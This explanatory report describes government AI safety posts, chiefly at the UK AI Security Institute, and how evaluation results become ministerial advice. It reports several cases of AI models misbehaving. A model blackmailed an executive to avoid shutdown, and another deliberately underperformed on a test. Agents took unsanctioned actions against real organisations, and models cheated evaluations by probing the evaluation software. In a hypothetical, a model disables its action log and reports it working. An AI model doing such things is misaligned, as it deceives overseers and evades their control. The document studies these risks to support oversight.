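# Senior AI safety and alignment posts in government, and how they link policy with technical evaluation

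## Why governments appointed AI safety leads

An AI safety lead is a senior official who is responsible for a public body's judgement of whether advanced AI systems are safe, and who connects the people writing policy with the people running the tests. The first such posts date from 2023, when the British government set up a taskforce to study the most capable models. The best-known posts are now in the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the European Commission's AI Office. Governments created them because the companies that build these systems know far more about them than the ministers who must decide what to do, and few officials could check what the companies told them.

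### The basic terms

A *developer* is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A *supplier* is an organisation that a government pays for AI systems, testing or research, such as a security firm that a ministry hires to write hacking tests. One company can be both. In February 2025, as ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reported, the British government agreed with Anthropic to explore what the company's assistant, Claude, could do in public services, while AISI continued to evaluate its models. If a department then buys Claude, the safety lead is judging a firm that colleagues in government want to do business with.

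An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. To find out how much a model helps amateurs, evaluators may run an uplift study, in which they give one group of novices a model and another only the internet, then compare how far each group gets on the same task. To find out what a user can extract from a model, evaluators try to word requests so that they get past its safeguards, which is sometimes very easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, cites work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough. Evaluations that an outside body runs before the developer releases the model are usually called pre-deployment testing.

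Evaluators use a *threat model*, a written account of how a harm could come about, to decide what to test. For example, it might list the steps a person with no laboratory training would take to grow a dangerous pathogen, and mark where such people usually fail. If they can find the textbook facts easily but fail to rescue experiments that have gone wrong, evaluators should test whether the AI model can troubleshoot experiments, rather than quiz it on biology.

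*Alignment* means both the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend and the research on that problem. If a programmer asks a model to make software pass its checks, a misaligned model may delete the checks instead of fixing the software. Bengio and colleagues' glossary leaves open whose intentions count, since they could be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. A company can treat that as a question about its product, but this is harder for a government because the developer and the public may want different things from the same model.

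### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. The model may be working exactly as its makers designed it. The British announcement of February 2025 listed the cases ministers had in mind, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

A misaligned model acts against its instructions, even when no person intends harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction for policymakers from a Washington think tank, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model worked inside a simulated company. The model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless the executive dropped the plan. In a second experiment, by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, a model taking a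 chemistry test read in a note that it would not be put into use if it scored too well. In its written reasoning, it concluded that it should get some answers wrong. Researchers staged both situations to see how the models would behave under pressure, and CSIS warns against treating the results as ordinary behaviour.

A chatbot that invents a court case fits neither category as safety leads mostly use the terms. The error may be serious, but nobody intended harm and the model was not working around an instruction.

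The distinction matters to a safety lead because the two problems call for different tests. For misuse, evaluators assess how much a model adds to what a criminal could already do, and many of the responses are familiar, such as refusing dangerous requests, monitoring accounts and calling the police. For misalignment, the model being tested can interfere with the result, as in the chemistry example. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models distinguished tests from real use more often than before, and that a dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

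CSIS thinks policymakers understand misuse better than misalignment, and the published remits lend this some support. According to NIST's page for the American centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's evaluations should concentrate on "demonstrable risks", namely cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page mentions covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems only in connection with foreign adversaries' systems. Britain's AI Security Institute has a broader remit. Its *About* page lists alignment as a research area, along with "control", the study of how to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned.

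### What ministers could not find out for themselves

Ministers have the authority to propose laws, refuse to buy a product, pay for defences against cyber-attack or put the intelligence agencies to work on a threat, but developers hold the models and most of the evidence about them. Developers know what data went into training, what safety problems turned up and how the model did in internal tests, and much of this stays private. Some of this secrecy is justified, for example to protect trade secrets or keep a model secure. The leading companies also have in-house systems that are more capable than anything they sell. A university or ministry can't simply build its own copy to study, because Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a state-of-the-art model in the hundreds of millions of dollars and found that it had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

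Even if a developer handed over everything, somebody in government would still have to interpret it, and AI test results are easy to misread. One study in the same survey adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of the more reliable versions. An official who saw only those scores would have thought the two versions about equally good. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, the evaluators may have prompted it badly, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

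Governments have reason not to leave safety decisions entirely to developers, even though developers have the best access and the most expertise. Many developers do test seriously. Several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and much of any harm would fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues also found no established way for anyone to check, before a model's release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable. I think this is the strongest argument for having public officials who can judge those risks.

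Britain's AI Security Institute gives much the same reason for its own existence, saying on its *Careers* page that responsible action on AI requires technical expertise "in the heart of government". In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists argues in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* that no federal institution yet has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work the administration has assigned. The federation was advocating a new laboratory, so it had reason to stress the shortage, but Bengio and colleagues also report that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity.

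Hiring a safety lead helps a government interpret technical evaluations, but it does less to get evaluators access to AI models. In the UK and the US, that access still depends on developers agreeing to it.

### The bodies and their names

The main bodies have changed names so often that documents may refer to one organisation by three names. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Under the announcement, it would prioritise national security and crime and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle also said that its work would not change. The science department, which first housed the institute, merged with the business department in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT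 and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). The institute now lists the Cabinet Office as its parent.

The US AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change MeriTalk covered in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. By October 2026 it had become CAISSI. The extra S comes from the Trump administration's decision to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a usage that some experts call more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The name therefore does not mean that the centre deals only with machines more intelligent than people. The centre has remained part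 of NIST throughout, despite a turnover of leaders that Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained about to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026).

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. The office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks.

### Five places to work

A safety lead's daily work depends heavily on the kind of organisation they work in. AISI is a government research institute. Shortly before the reorganisation, it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, according to its AI Security Institute page. A safety lead there can commission original research, including on alignment, and can pay outside scientists from a grant fund of more than £15 million. The institute tests models before and after release, and it gives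 away its testing software, Inspect.

CAISI, a testing centre in a standards agency, writes guidelines, helps industry draw up voluntary standards and signs voluntary testing agreements with developers. Its draft guide to uplift studies is open for public comment until February 2027. It also examines foreign models, and NIST lists assessments of systems from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The centre has instructions to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American technology. Its safety lead therefore works for a body that both tests the industry's products and defends the industry's interests abroad. AISI's published mission does not combine these two roles.

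At a regulator such as the AI Office, a test result can lead to a legal demand, so the evidence must satisfy the office's own scientists and withstand legal challenges from the developer.

Some countries have preferred a coordinating hub. France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, links existing public laboratories and agencies instead of replacing them with a new body. The lead of such a hub has few evaluators of their own and spends more time getting evaluators at the member organisations to agree on who tests what.

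The last setting is a department that buys AI. Officials there want to know whether a particular system, with its safeguards, is fit to handle tax letters or medical records, which is a narrower question than whether a model is dangerous to the world. The work often falls to a *chief AI officer*, the official responsible for a department's or agency's own use of AI. Buyers can draw on the testers' expertise. For example, the American centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement for USAi, a service through which agencies use AI models.

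People move between these settings. Adam Beaumont, listed on AISI's page as interim director, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

### Titles, ministers and czars

Hardly anyone in these jobs has the title "alignment and safety lead". AISI's page lists a director, chief technology officer, chief scientist and research director, who each do part of the work. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the same time. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced her new titles in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became Vice-Chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which is not the 2023 taskforce. A government's safety lead is easier to identify by who signs off the judgement on a model than by job title.

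A minister makes decisions and answers to parliament for them, while a safety lead answers for the quality of the evidence and advice behind them. Work on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was divided in a similar way. Staff at the AI Security Institute helped to run the secretariat, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, contributed a foreword. Advice can also go directly to the prime minister. On 30 November 2026 Downing Street published a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026).

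An "AI czar" has a different role. In October 2026 President Trump gave that title to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and chose him to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its other members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the director of the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. It will consult companies, consumers and religious organisations. That description does not require Clayton to judge test results, which remains CAISSI's job. The two roles may be becoming more closely linked, however. Eight days after the appointment, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's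 senior officials were to move to the White House.

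## What the senior posts involve

In Britain, two people are responsible for judging test results and advising ministers on them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised both posts in June 2026, and its job adverts are the fullest public record of what a safety lead does. According to the *Director AISI* advert, the Director leads on policy, national security and operations, while the Chief Research Officer leads on scientific direction, technical capability and research impact. They are "equal co-leaders" of about 200 staff and share responsibility for the institute's strategy, delivery and reputation.

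### The Director

The Director deals mostly with people outside the institute. The Director turns findings from AISI's researchers, and questions and concerns from the national security community, into advice that a minister can act on, sometimes at very short notice. The Director also sets the UK's goals and strategy for international cooperation on AI safety and represents the country in talks with other governments.

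The Director must win developers' cooperation while staying independent of them, and these aims can conflict. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. A Director who embarrasses a developer in public may therefore wait longer for its next model, but one who never criticises developers may lose the public trust that the advertised role also requires.

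Senior staff also manage the organisation's budget, security, ethics and risk controls. The *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an accident in July 2026 that shows how much can depend on this work. AISI was testing whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software with little supervision, could solve a hacking challenge. It runs such tests with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off, because it wants to know what a criminal could get out of the model. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute published an account a week later.

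That incident is hard to assign to one co-leader. The Chief Research Officer is responsible for scientific questions, such as how to design a test, while the Director is responsible for security and risk management. Deciding whether a test is worth running with an internet connection involves both responsibilities.

### The Chief Research Officer

According to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Chief Research Officer*, the holder of this post is "personally accountable" for the institute's scientific and technical impact. The officer gets information from AISI's research teams and from direct contact with developers, foreign partners and leading researchers. The officer's main decision is what the institute should work on. For example, if models were improving much faster at hacking than at biology, the officer might move engineers from the biology team to the hacking team, and would have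 to defend that choice if a biological risk then emerged.

The Chief Research Officer also advises ministers, senior officials and the national security community directly. The advert does not require this advice to go through the Director.

The two posts require different experience. A Chief Research Officer needs a significant body of original research on the most advanced AI. A Director needs a record of advising ministers and running a complex organisation, but may have limited knowledge of AI if they show they can learn quickly. Such a Director would rely on the Chief Research Officer to explain what results mean, and would in turn tell the Chief Research Officer, who may never have worked in government, which officials can act on them.

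### Who holds the posts

Henry de Zoete became Director in August 2026, when Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ. uktech.news' *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* describes de Zoete as a long-standing government adviser on AI who helped set up the institute and earlier founded the company Look After My Bills. His knowledge of government and experience of building an organisation fit the Director's advert well.

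AISI does not appear to have named a Chief Research Officer by early December 2026. When it announced de Zoete's appointment, it also named Nate Burnikell as Chief Strategy Officer. On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the institute's behalf to warn him about the pace of AI, and the AI Security Institute introduced both as its "Directors". Burnikell's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, still lists him as Chief Strategy Officer. He may be filling the second post until a scientist arrives, or AISI may have changed the plan it advertised in June. Either way, the two people who warned the Prime Minister about a highly technical matter did not come up through AI research, though Burnikell had previously managed the institute's research teams.

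### The Research Unit

One level down, the largest job is Deputy Director of the Research Unit, which has around 120 researchers, engineers and programme managers. AISI was recruiting for the post early in 2026 to cover a parental leave. According to the AI Security Institute's *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)*, two deputy directors lead the unit together and split its teams between them. The vacant post covered the core technology team and the teams that study chemical and biological dangers, AI's influence on people, society's ability to cope with AI, and evaluation methods. The other post presumably covered cyber-attacks and alignment, which are among the institute's remaining research areas.

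The institute asks for a Deputy Director who can follow complex technical material and ask the right questions about it, but who does not have to be a hands-on technical specialist. Research directors and team leads bring the Deputy Director results, problems and requests for staff. The Deputy Director decides which work has priority, judges whether it is on course, and passes on findings in a form the rest of government can use.

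Suppose the biology team reports that a new model helps novices with a laboratory procedure. A Deputy Director without a biology degree can still ask how many novices took part, whether the comparison group had internet access, and what the team would have concluded if the model had done slightly worse. But this only works if the team leads are candid. A generalist is less likely than a specialist to notice a flaw that nobody mentions, so a specialist has to check the work before it reaches the Deputy Director.

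### Strategy, testing and risk analysis

None of the adverts is for the Chief Strategy Officer, but the title suggests that the post covers the work of the strategy team, which had nine people when it advertised for a Strategy Lead. The team sets the institute's overall direction, helps its leaders make decisions and secures political support. Its members call themselves a source of "friendly scrutiny" on whether the institute is having any effect.

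The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* is responsible for all AI security advice to ministers that cuts across several subjects. The Strategy Lead receives material from the research teams and ministers' private offices, decides what a minister needs to know and how to frame it, and sends up briefings, including those for Parliament. The role also involves clearing legal and policy obstacles to the research. Recent examples were reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's anti-hacking law, and to the rules on testing for explicit material. Evaluators needed help with the testing rules because checking whether a model will generate an illegal image may produce one.

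A different official runs the tests as projects. AISI calls this post Strategy and Delivery Lead, and its *AI Model Evaluations* advert does not require previous experience of AI. The lead receives a model and a timetable from a developer, coordinates the developer's staff and AISI's evaluators, and chases whatever is late. Other people make the scientific decisions. At the end, the lead has to make sure that ministers and senior officials across government have agreed the report. A fairly junior official handles this step, which is one of the most delicate in the process because anyone who must agree the report may ask for changes.

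Less detail is available about risk analysis. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was seeking a workstream lead for "Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations" in its alignment team. Judging by the title, the lead would work out how AI agents could cause harm, decide which of those routes are plausible enough to investigate, and give the evaluators threat models to test against. The July incident would be useful evidence for this work because agents did something their testers had not intended.

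Briefing ministers is a written responsibility of the Director, the Chief Research Officer and the Strategy Lead, and the Deputy Director also works closely with ministers. This gives the institute plenty of ways to reach a minister, but a finding may pass through several people before it arrives, and each of them can make it clearer or weaker.

### What leading alignment work adds

Much of this would be the same if AISI only studied misuse. Alignment work differs partly because it is harder to know what to study. A team working on fraud can ask the police what fraudsters do, but nobody has comparable experience of a highly capable AI system pursuing its own aims. An alignment lead therefore has to decide which questions are worth asking, often before there is any incident to learn from.

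The AI Security Institute's *Strategy & Operations Manager* describes AISI's method of breaking the problem into smaller technical ones. One might be how a person can check a model's answer to a question they could not have answered themselves. The team then does some of the research itself and funds the rest through a grant programme, the Alignment Project. It looks especially for outside researchers who have relevant skills but have not worked on alignment. A mathematician, for example, might have useful ideas about checking long proofs without knowing much about AI. The team grew from 4 to 16 people in six months.

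To test alignment, evaluators give a model an ordinary task and see whether it does something nobody asked for. AISI's published research questions include how reliably systems behave as intended, and whether they could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. A lead has to judge how much reassurance to take from a clean result, which is difficult when misbehaviour is rare. If a model misbehaved once in every 1,000 runs on average, and the runs were independent, a test of 122 runs would miss the behaviour about 89 per cent of the time.

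Finally, alignment leads advise ministers about harms that have not happened yet. The letter of 29 November is an example. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), its writers found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They thought AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but described themselves as "highly uncertain". They also thought AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

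A minister could reasonably object that this is speculative. The July incident is only limited evidence for the letter's argument, because AISI had deliberately loosened the safeguards. But the claim that nobody has shown the techniques will work is easier to defend than a prediction that they will fail, and it may be enough to justify action. Burnham seems to have thought so. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked AISI to publish the letter, announced a new cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and gave AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards.

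### Geoffrey Irving's time as chief scientist

Geoffrey Irving was the person most associated with this work at AISI. Irving had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, and agreed in December 2023 to join the institute as a research director from April 2024. Irving's stated reason, in *Why I joined AISI*, was that coordination is important and under-resourced. This motive, slightly unusual for a scientist, suggests that Irving saw the post as a way to get developers and governments to act together as well as to do research.

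As chief scientist, Irving worked across the whole range of risks. Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* covers evaluations of new models, attempts to break their safeguards, and threat models in areas such as biosecurity. Irving worried most that the theory of machine learning remained fragile even as models overtook experts on critical security tasks. Researchers could see that a safety technique had worked in the cases they tried, but had little theory for predicting whether it would keep working. Some of the institute's research therefore sought stronger guarantees.

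Test scores might look fine for years while the theory behind them stayed weak. Somebody has to understand the theory well enough to tell ministers when it is weak, and an official who only managed evaluations would find that difficult.

Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* in May 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He called the institute his favourite job so far and thought it had done much to sharpen discussion of AI risk within the British government, so there is no reason to read his departure as a protest. By August, the 80,000 Hours podcast was introducing him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on superintelligence alignment.

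AISI advertised for a Chief Research Officer the month after Irving's announcement. Jade Leung then stepped back from the full-time post of chief technology officer at the end of September, for what the Cabinet Office described as personal circumstances. The institute had lost two of its most senior technical leaders within a few months. It has other research leaders, and Leung remains as Vice-Chair, but that does not establish who now makes the final decision in a scientific dispute.

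### A disagreement over a warning

In a hypothetical case, a developer lends AISI an unreleased model ten days before launch. Evaluators run it 200 times on office work in a simulated company. In six runs, the model switches off the log of its actions and then reports that the log is working normally. The Chief Research Officer thinks this is deception and wants to warn ministers the same day. The Director wants another week of tests because the model may have misunderstood a badly written instruction, and a false alarm would damage the institute's standing with ministers and the developer.

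The job descriptions give the stronger position on scientific questions to the Chief Research Officer, who leads on scientific direction and is one of the government's main sources of technical judgement. The Director can press for more tests, but has no obvious authority to overrule a colleague on how to interpret the first 200 runs.

The Director can't keep the matter from ministers either. Both adverts require the postholder to give them "clear, timely and authoritative advice", and neither makes this duty depend on the other leader's consent. The official running the test must also get ministers to agree the final report, so they should hear about the six runs eventually. The co-leaders' real disagreement is over whether ministers hear now or next week, and how worried they should be.

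The adverts do not define "timely" or specify what level of evidence a warning needs. They also do not require the Chief Research Officer to show the Director a warning before sending it. Both leaders deal with developers, so it is unclear which of them should ask this developer to delay its launch.

The adverts also don't name anyone to decide if the two remain deadlocked. The institute may have internal rules for this, but the decision would most likely go to the official above them both. In June that was probably Oliver Ilott, the director general for emerging technology and AI, whose office was handling recruitment for both jobs. He would have been well informed to judge, since he was AISI's founding director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. But he moved in August to lead the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet,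 according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

If the roles were reversed, and the Director wanted to warn ministers while the Chief Research Officer saw nothing in the six runs, the Director would be in a weaker position. The Director is supposed to work with the Chief Research Officer to make sure that advice has a robust technical basis, and could hardly claim that it did if the Chief Research Officer objected. The written duties therefore make it easier for the Chief Research Officer than for the Director to warn ministers alone. That seems right for a safety body, provided that the Chief Research Officer does not use up ministers' patience on weak evidence.

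The two would probably do best to send one short note that day. It could cover the six runs, both interpretations and when to expect more results. A minister could then decide whether to ask the developer to wait, knowing how far the experts disagreed.

### Two leaders or one

The main argument for two leaders is that very few people could do both jobs. It would be hard to find a distinguished researcher who has also advised ministers, run a large organisation and worked with intelligence agencies, and AISI would be in trouble when that person left. With two routes to ministers, a warning can also still reach them if one leader finds it inconvenient.

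But with two leaders, ministers can choose whichever account they prefer, and developers can take their complaints to whichever leader is more sympathetic. After a serious mistake, each leader could blame the other's half of the job. The partnership is also less equal than the title suggests. AISI pays the Chief Research Officer more but expects the Director to stay for at least three years and the Chief Research Officer for only one, so an established Director could work with a series of newcomers.

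The United States tried a different arrangement in April 2024, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano Head of AI Safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The job was to design and conduct tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. Unlike AISI's Chief Research Officer, Christiano worked under a single director, Elizabeth Kelly. This made it clear who would settle any disagreement between them, but it also meant a director could stop a technical warning from going further. Kelly left in February 2025, and it is unclear whether the title of Head of AI Safety remained in use after the institute changed its name that June.

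The case for keeping two leaders at AISI is stronger than the case for having one, because a suppressed warning could do more harm than a confused one. Having two leaders would require some rules that the adverts lack. Either leader should be free to warn ministers after showing the other the text. One of them, most naturally the Director, should have sole command during a security incident, because there is no time to work out whether the problem is scientific or operational when AI agents are attacking strangers on the internet.

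## How test results become advice to ministers

The best-documented British case of a test result reaching ministers is AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and had let the institute test before release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published on 13 April, reports that the model took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before. On 15 April, two ministers cited the institute's testing in an open letter to business leaders. Much of what happened between the test and the letter is private, but AISI's technical posts and job adverts show most of the steps such a finding has to go through.

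### From a policy question to a test

Testing should start with a decision that somebody in government has to make, such as whether ministers should tell ordinary companies to prepare for attacks that an AI model carries out by itself. A test result could change the answer to that question, whereas "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague for an evaluator to answer. At AISI, the Strategy Lead is well placed to agree the wording of the question with ministers' offices and with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend themselves online. The safety lead should ask what the government would do differently after a high score and after a low one, and if nobody knows, the evaluators should test something more useful.

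Risk analysts then write the threat model. Here it might describe a criminal who buys a stolen password, logs in to a small firm's network and tells an AI model to carry out the rest of the attack. The safety lead checks this account with people who investigate real attacks, because analysts can easily favour harms that the evaluators already know how to measure. The threat model also limits what the test can show. This criminal is already inside the network, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model could break in.

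AISI evaluators turn a threat model about hacking into a test in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in one system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts the institute's collection at 95 narrow tasks across four difficulty levels. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to chain many such steps together. Mythos Preview took over a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

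The safety lead compares the test design with the threat model and looks for what the designers left out. AISI's cyber ranges, for example, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. They resemble a careless small firm's network but are a poor model of a bank's. Leaving out defences is reasonable in a first test, provided that ministers know about it.

### Running the test

Evaluators run the model repeatedly, while a delivery lead keeps the work to the developer's timetable. The safety lead checks that the set-up works, that rival models get an equal chance and that the security team has approved the environment. These checks also matter outside the laboratory. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that investigators of the July 2026 accident counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 affected runs.

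A faulty set-up can lower a model's score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes a hacking task that staff had accidentally made impossible. The model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and triggered a security alert.

Cheating can raise a model's test score. Every model that AISI checked for cheating sometimes tried it, for example by searching the internet for the answer or probing the evaluation software for it. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards helped little, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Staff therefore read the transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a capability score. The institute knows of no published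 result that cheating has inflated, but it would not know about cheating that went undetected.

### What ten attempts can show

The analysts begin with a success rate, p = k/n, for k successes in n independent attempts. Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 gives p = 0.3. They also need the standard error, which measures how far luck alone would typically move the rate if they repeated the whole test:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/10) ≈ 0.145

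The standard error is about 14 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, the true rate probably lies within two standard errors of the measured one, here between 1 and 59 per cent. The rule is unreliable for so few attempts, and an exact calculation gives 7 to 65 per cent. Ten attempts showed that the model could take over this network, but were too few to give a minister a reliable estimate of how often it would.

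The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished none of its ten attempts. With an observed success rate of zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model could never succeed. A better measure is the highest true rate at which that many failures in a row would still be plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound of roughly 3/n. A model with 0 successes in 60 attempts could therefore still have a true rate near 5 per cent.

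For 0 in 10, the shortcut gives 30 per cent and the exact answer is 26. Opus 4.6 might therefore be able to finish the range about one time in four, so the counts of 3 and 0 alone don't prove that Mythos Preview is better. AISI had other evidence that it was. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, which is a more informative comparison because it includes progress made in failed attempts. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

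The same arithmetic applies to changes over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, a rate 30 percentage points higher than the April version's. That difference has a standard error of about 21 points, so luck could easily explain it. It is weak support for telling a minister that the model became twice as good within weeks. The new version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because the April version had never finished that range.

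More attempts would make the estimate more precise, but they are expensive. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts. To bring it down to 5 percentage points for a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time, AISI would need 84 attempts, each using up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). AISI's *Optimal stopping* (August 2026) describes a tool, released by the institute, that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stabilised. In trials on public tests, it saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned runs. It requires extra data when a model seems to succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, because one rare success may be what the evaluators are looking for.

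A small standard error does not prove that a result applies widely, though people often treat it as proof. After ten attempts at The Last Ones, a thousand more would settle the success rate on that range but reveal almost nothing about other networks. The safety lead should therefore ask how many different tasks a percentage is based on, as well as how many runs. AISI's estimates for the longest hacking tasks, for instance, rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

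### Why a capability score is usually a minimum

A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task. A failure proves less, because the model may have been badly prompted or had too few tools or too little time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measured the effect of time by raising the number of tokens each model could use and tracking how its score changed. About 8 per cent of the institute's narrow hacking tasks were solved only when the limit reached 10 million tokens or more.

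The evaluators also estimated the longest task that the best models could finish 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the estimate was about 2 hours. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours. An official who saw only the first estimate would have greatly underestimated what the models could do. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

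*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators report capability as a curve across compute budgets, not as one number, and use the same range of budgets when comparing generations of models. Few ministers will want to study a curve, but a briefing can easily give two points on it and mention whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

More computing power does not always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model in AISI's study stopped improving within its usual budget. A score can also be lower than the model could achieve on the test and still overstate the danger outside it. For example, Mythos Preview would probably have done better on The Last Ones with more tokens, but would probably have done worse if somebody had been defending the network.

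### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would when nobody is checking.

In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported on four Anthropic models in 297 scenarios. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and worked alone on a task, such as changing how a future model would behave. AI graders and human reviewers looked for sabotage and found no case in which a model began it of its own accord.

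If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero cases in 297 scenarios gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the rate. That bound applies only to situations like the ones in the test, and only if the models behave the same way in real use. AISI found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. This does not show that they noticed without being asked, or that noticing changed their behaviour. But it leaves some doubt about whether they would behave the same way in real use, and more runs would not remove that doubt because each one would also be a test.

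The same study included a harder test, in which the model took over a half-finished task from an assistant that had already started to sabotage it. Mythos Preview carried on with the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview carried on after its predecessor had reasoned about sabotage, its private reasoning did not match what it told the user. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5 to 8 per cent, and AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview's was so much higher.

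A safety lead could accurately tell ministers that evaluators saw no spontaneous sabotage in these tests. Saying that the model does not sabotage research would go beyond the evidence. So would saying that it sabotages research 7 per cent of the time, because the evaluators had set up that sabotage in advance.

### Challenge and written judgement

Before the institute sends out a finding, someone who did not run the test should try to refute it. At AISI, the Chief Research Officer is the natural person to organise this. The lead checks that the reviewers have seen the transcripts, not just a summary. The most common problem is probably lack of time. AISI has warned that pressure to keep up with rapid releases may make it hard for outside evaluators to verify their results properly.

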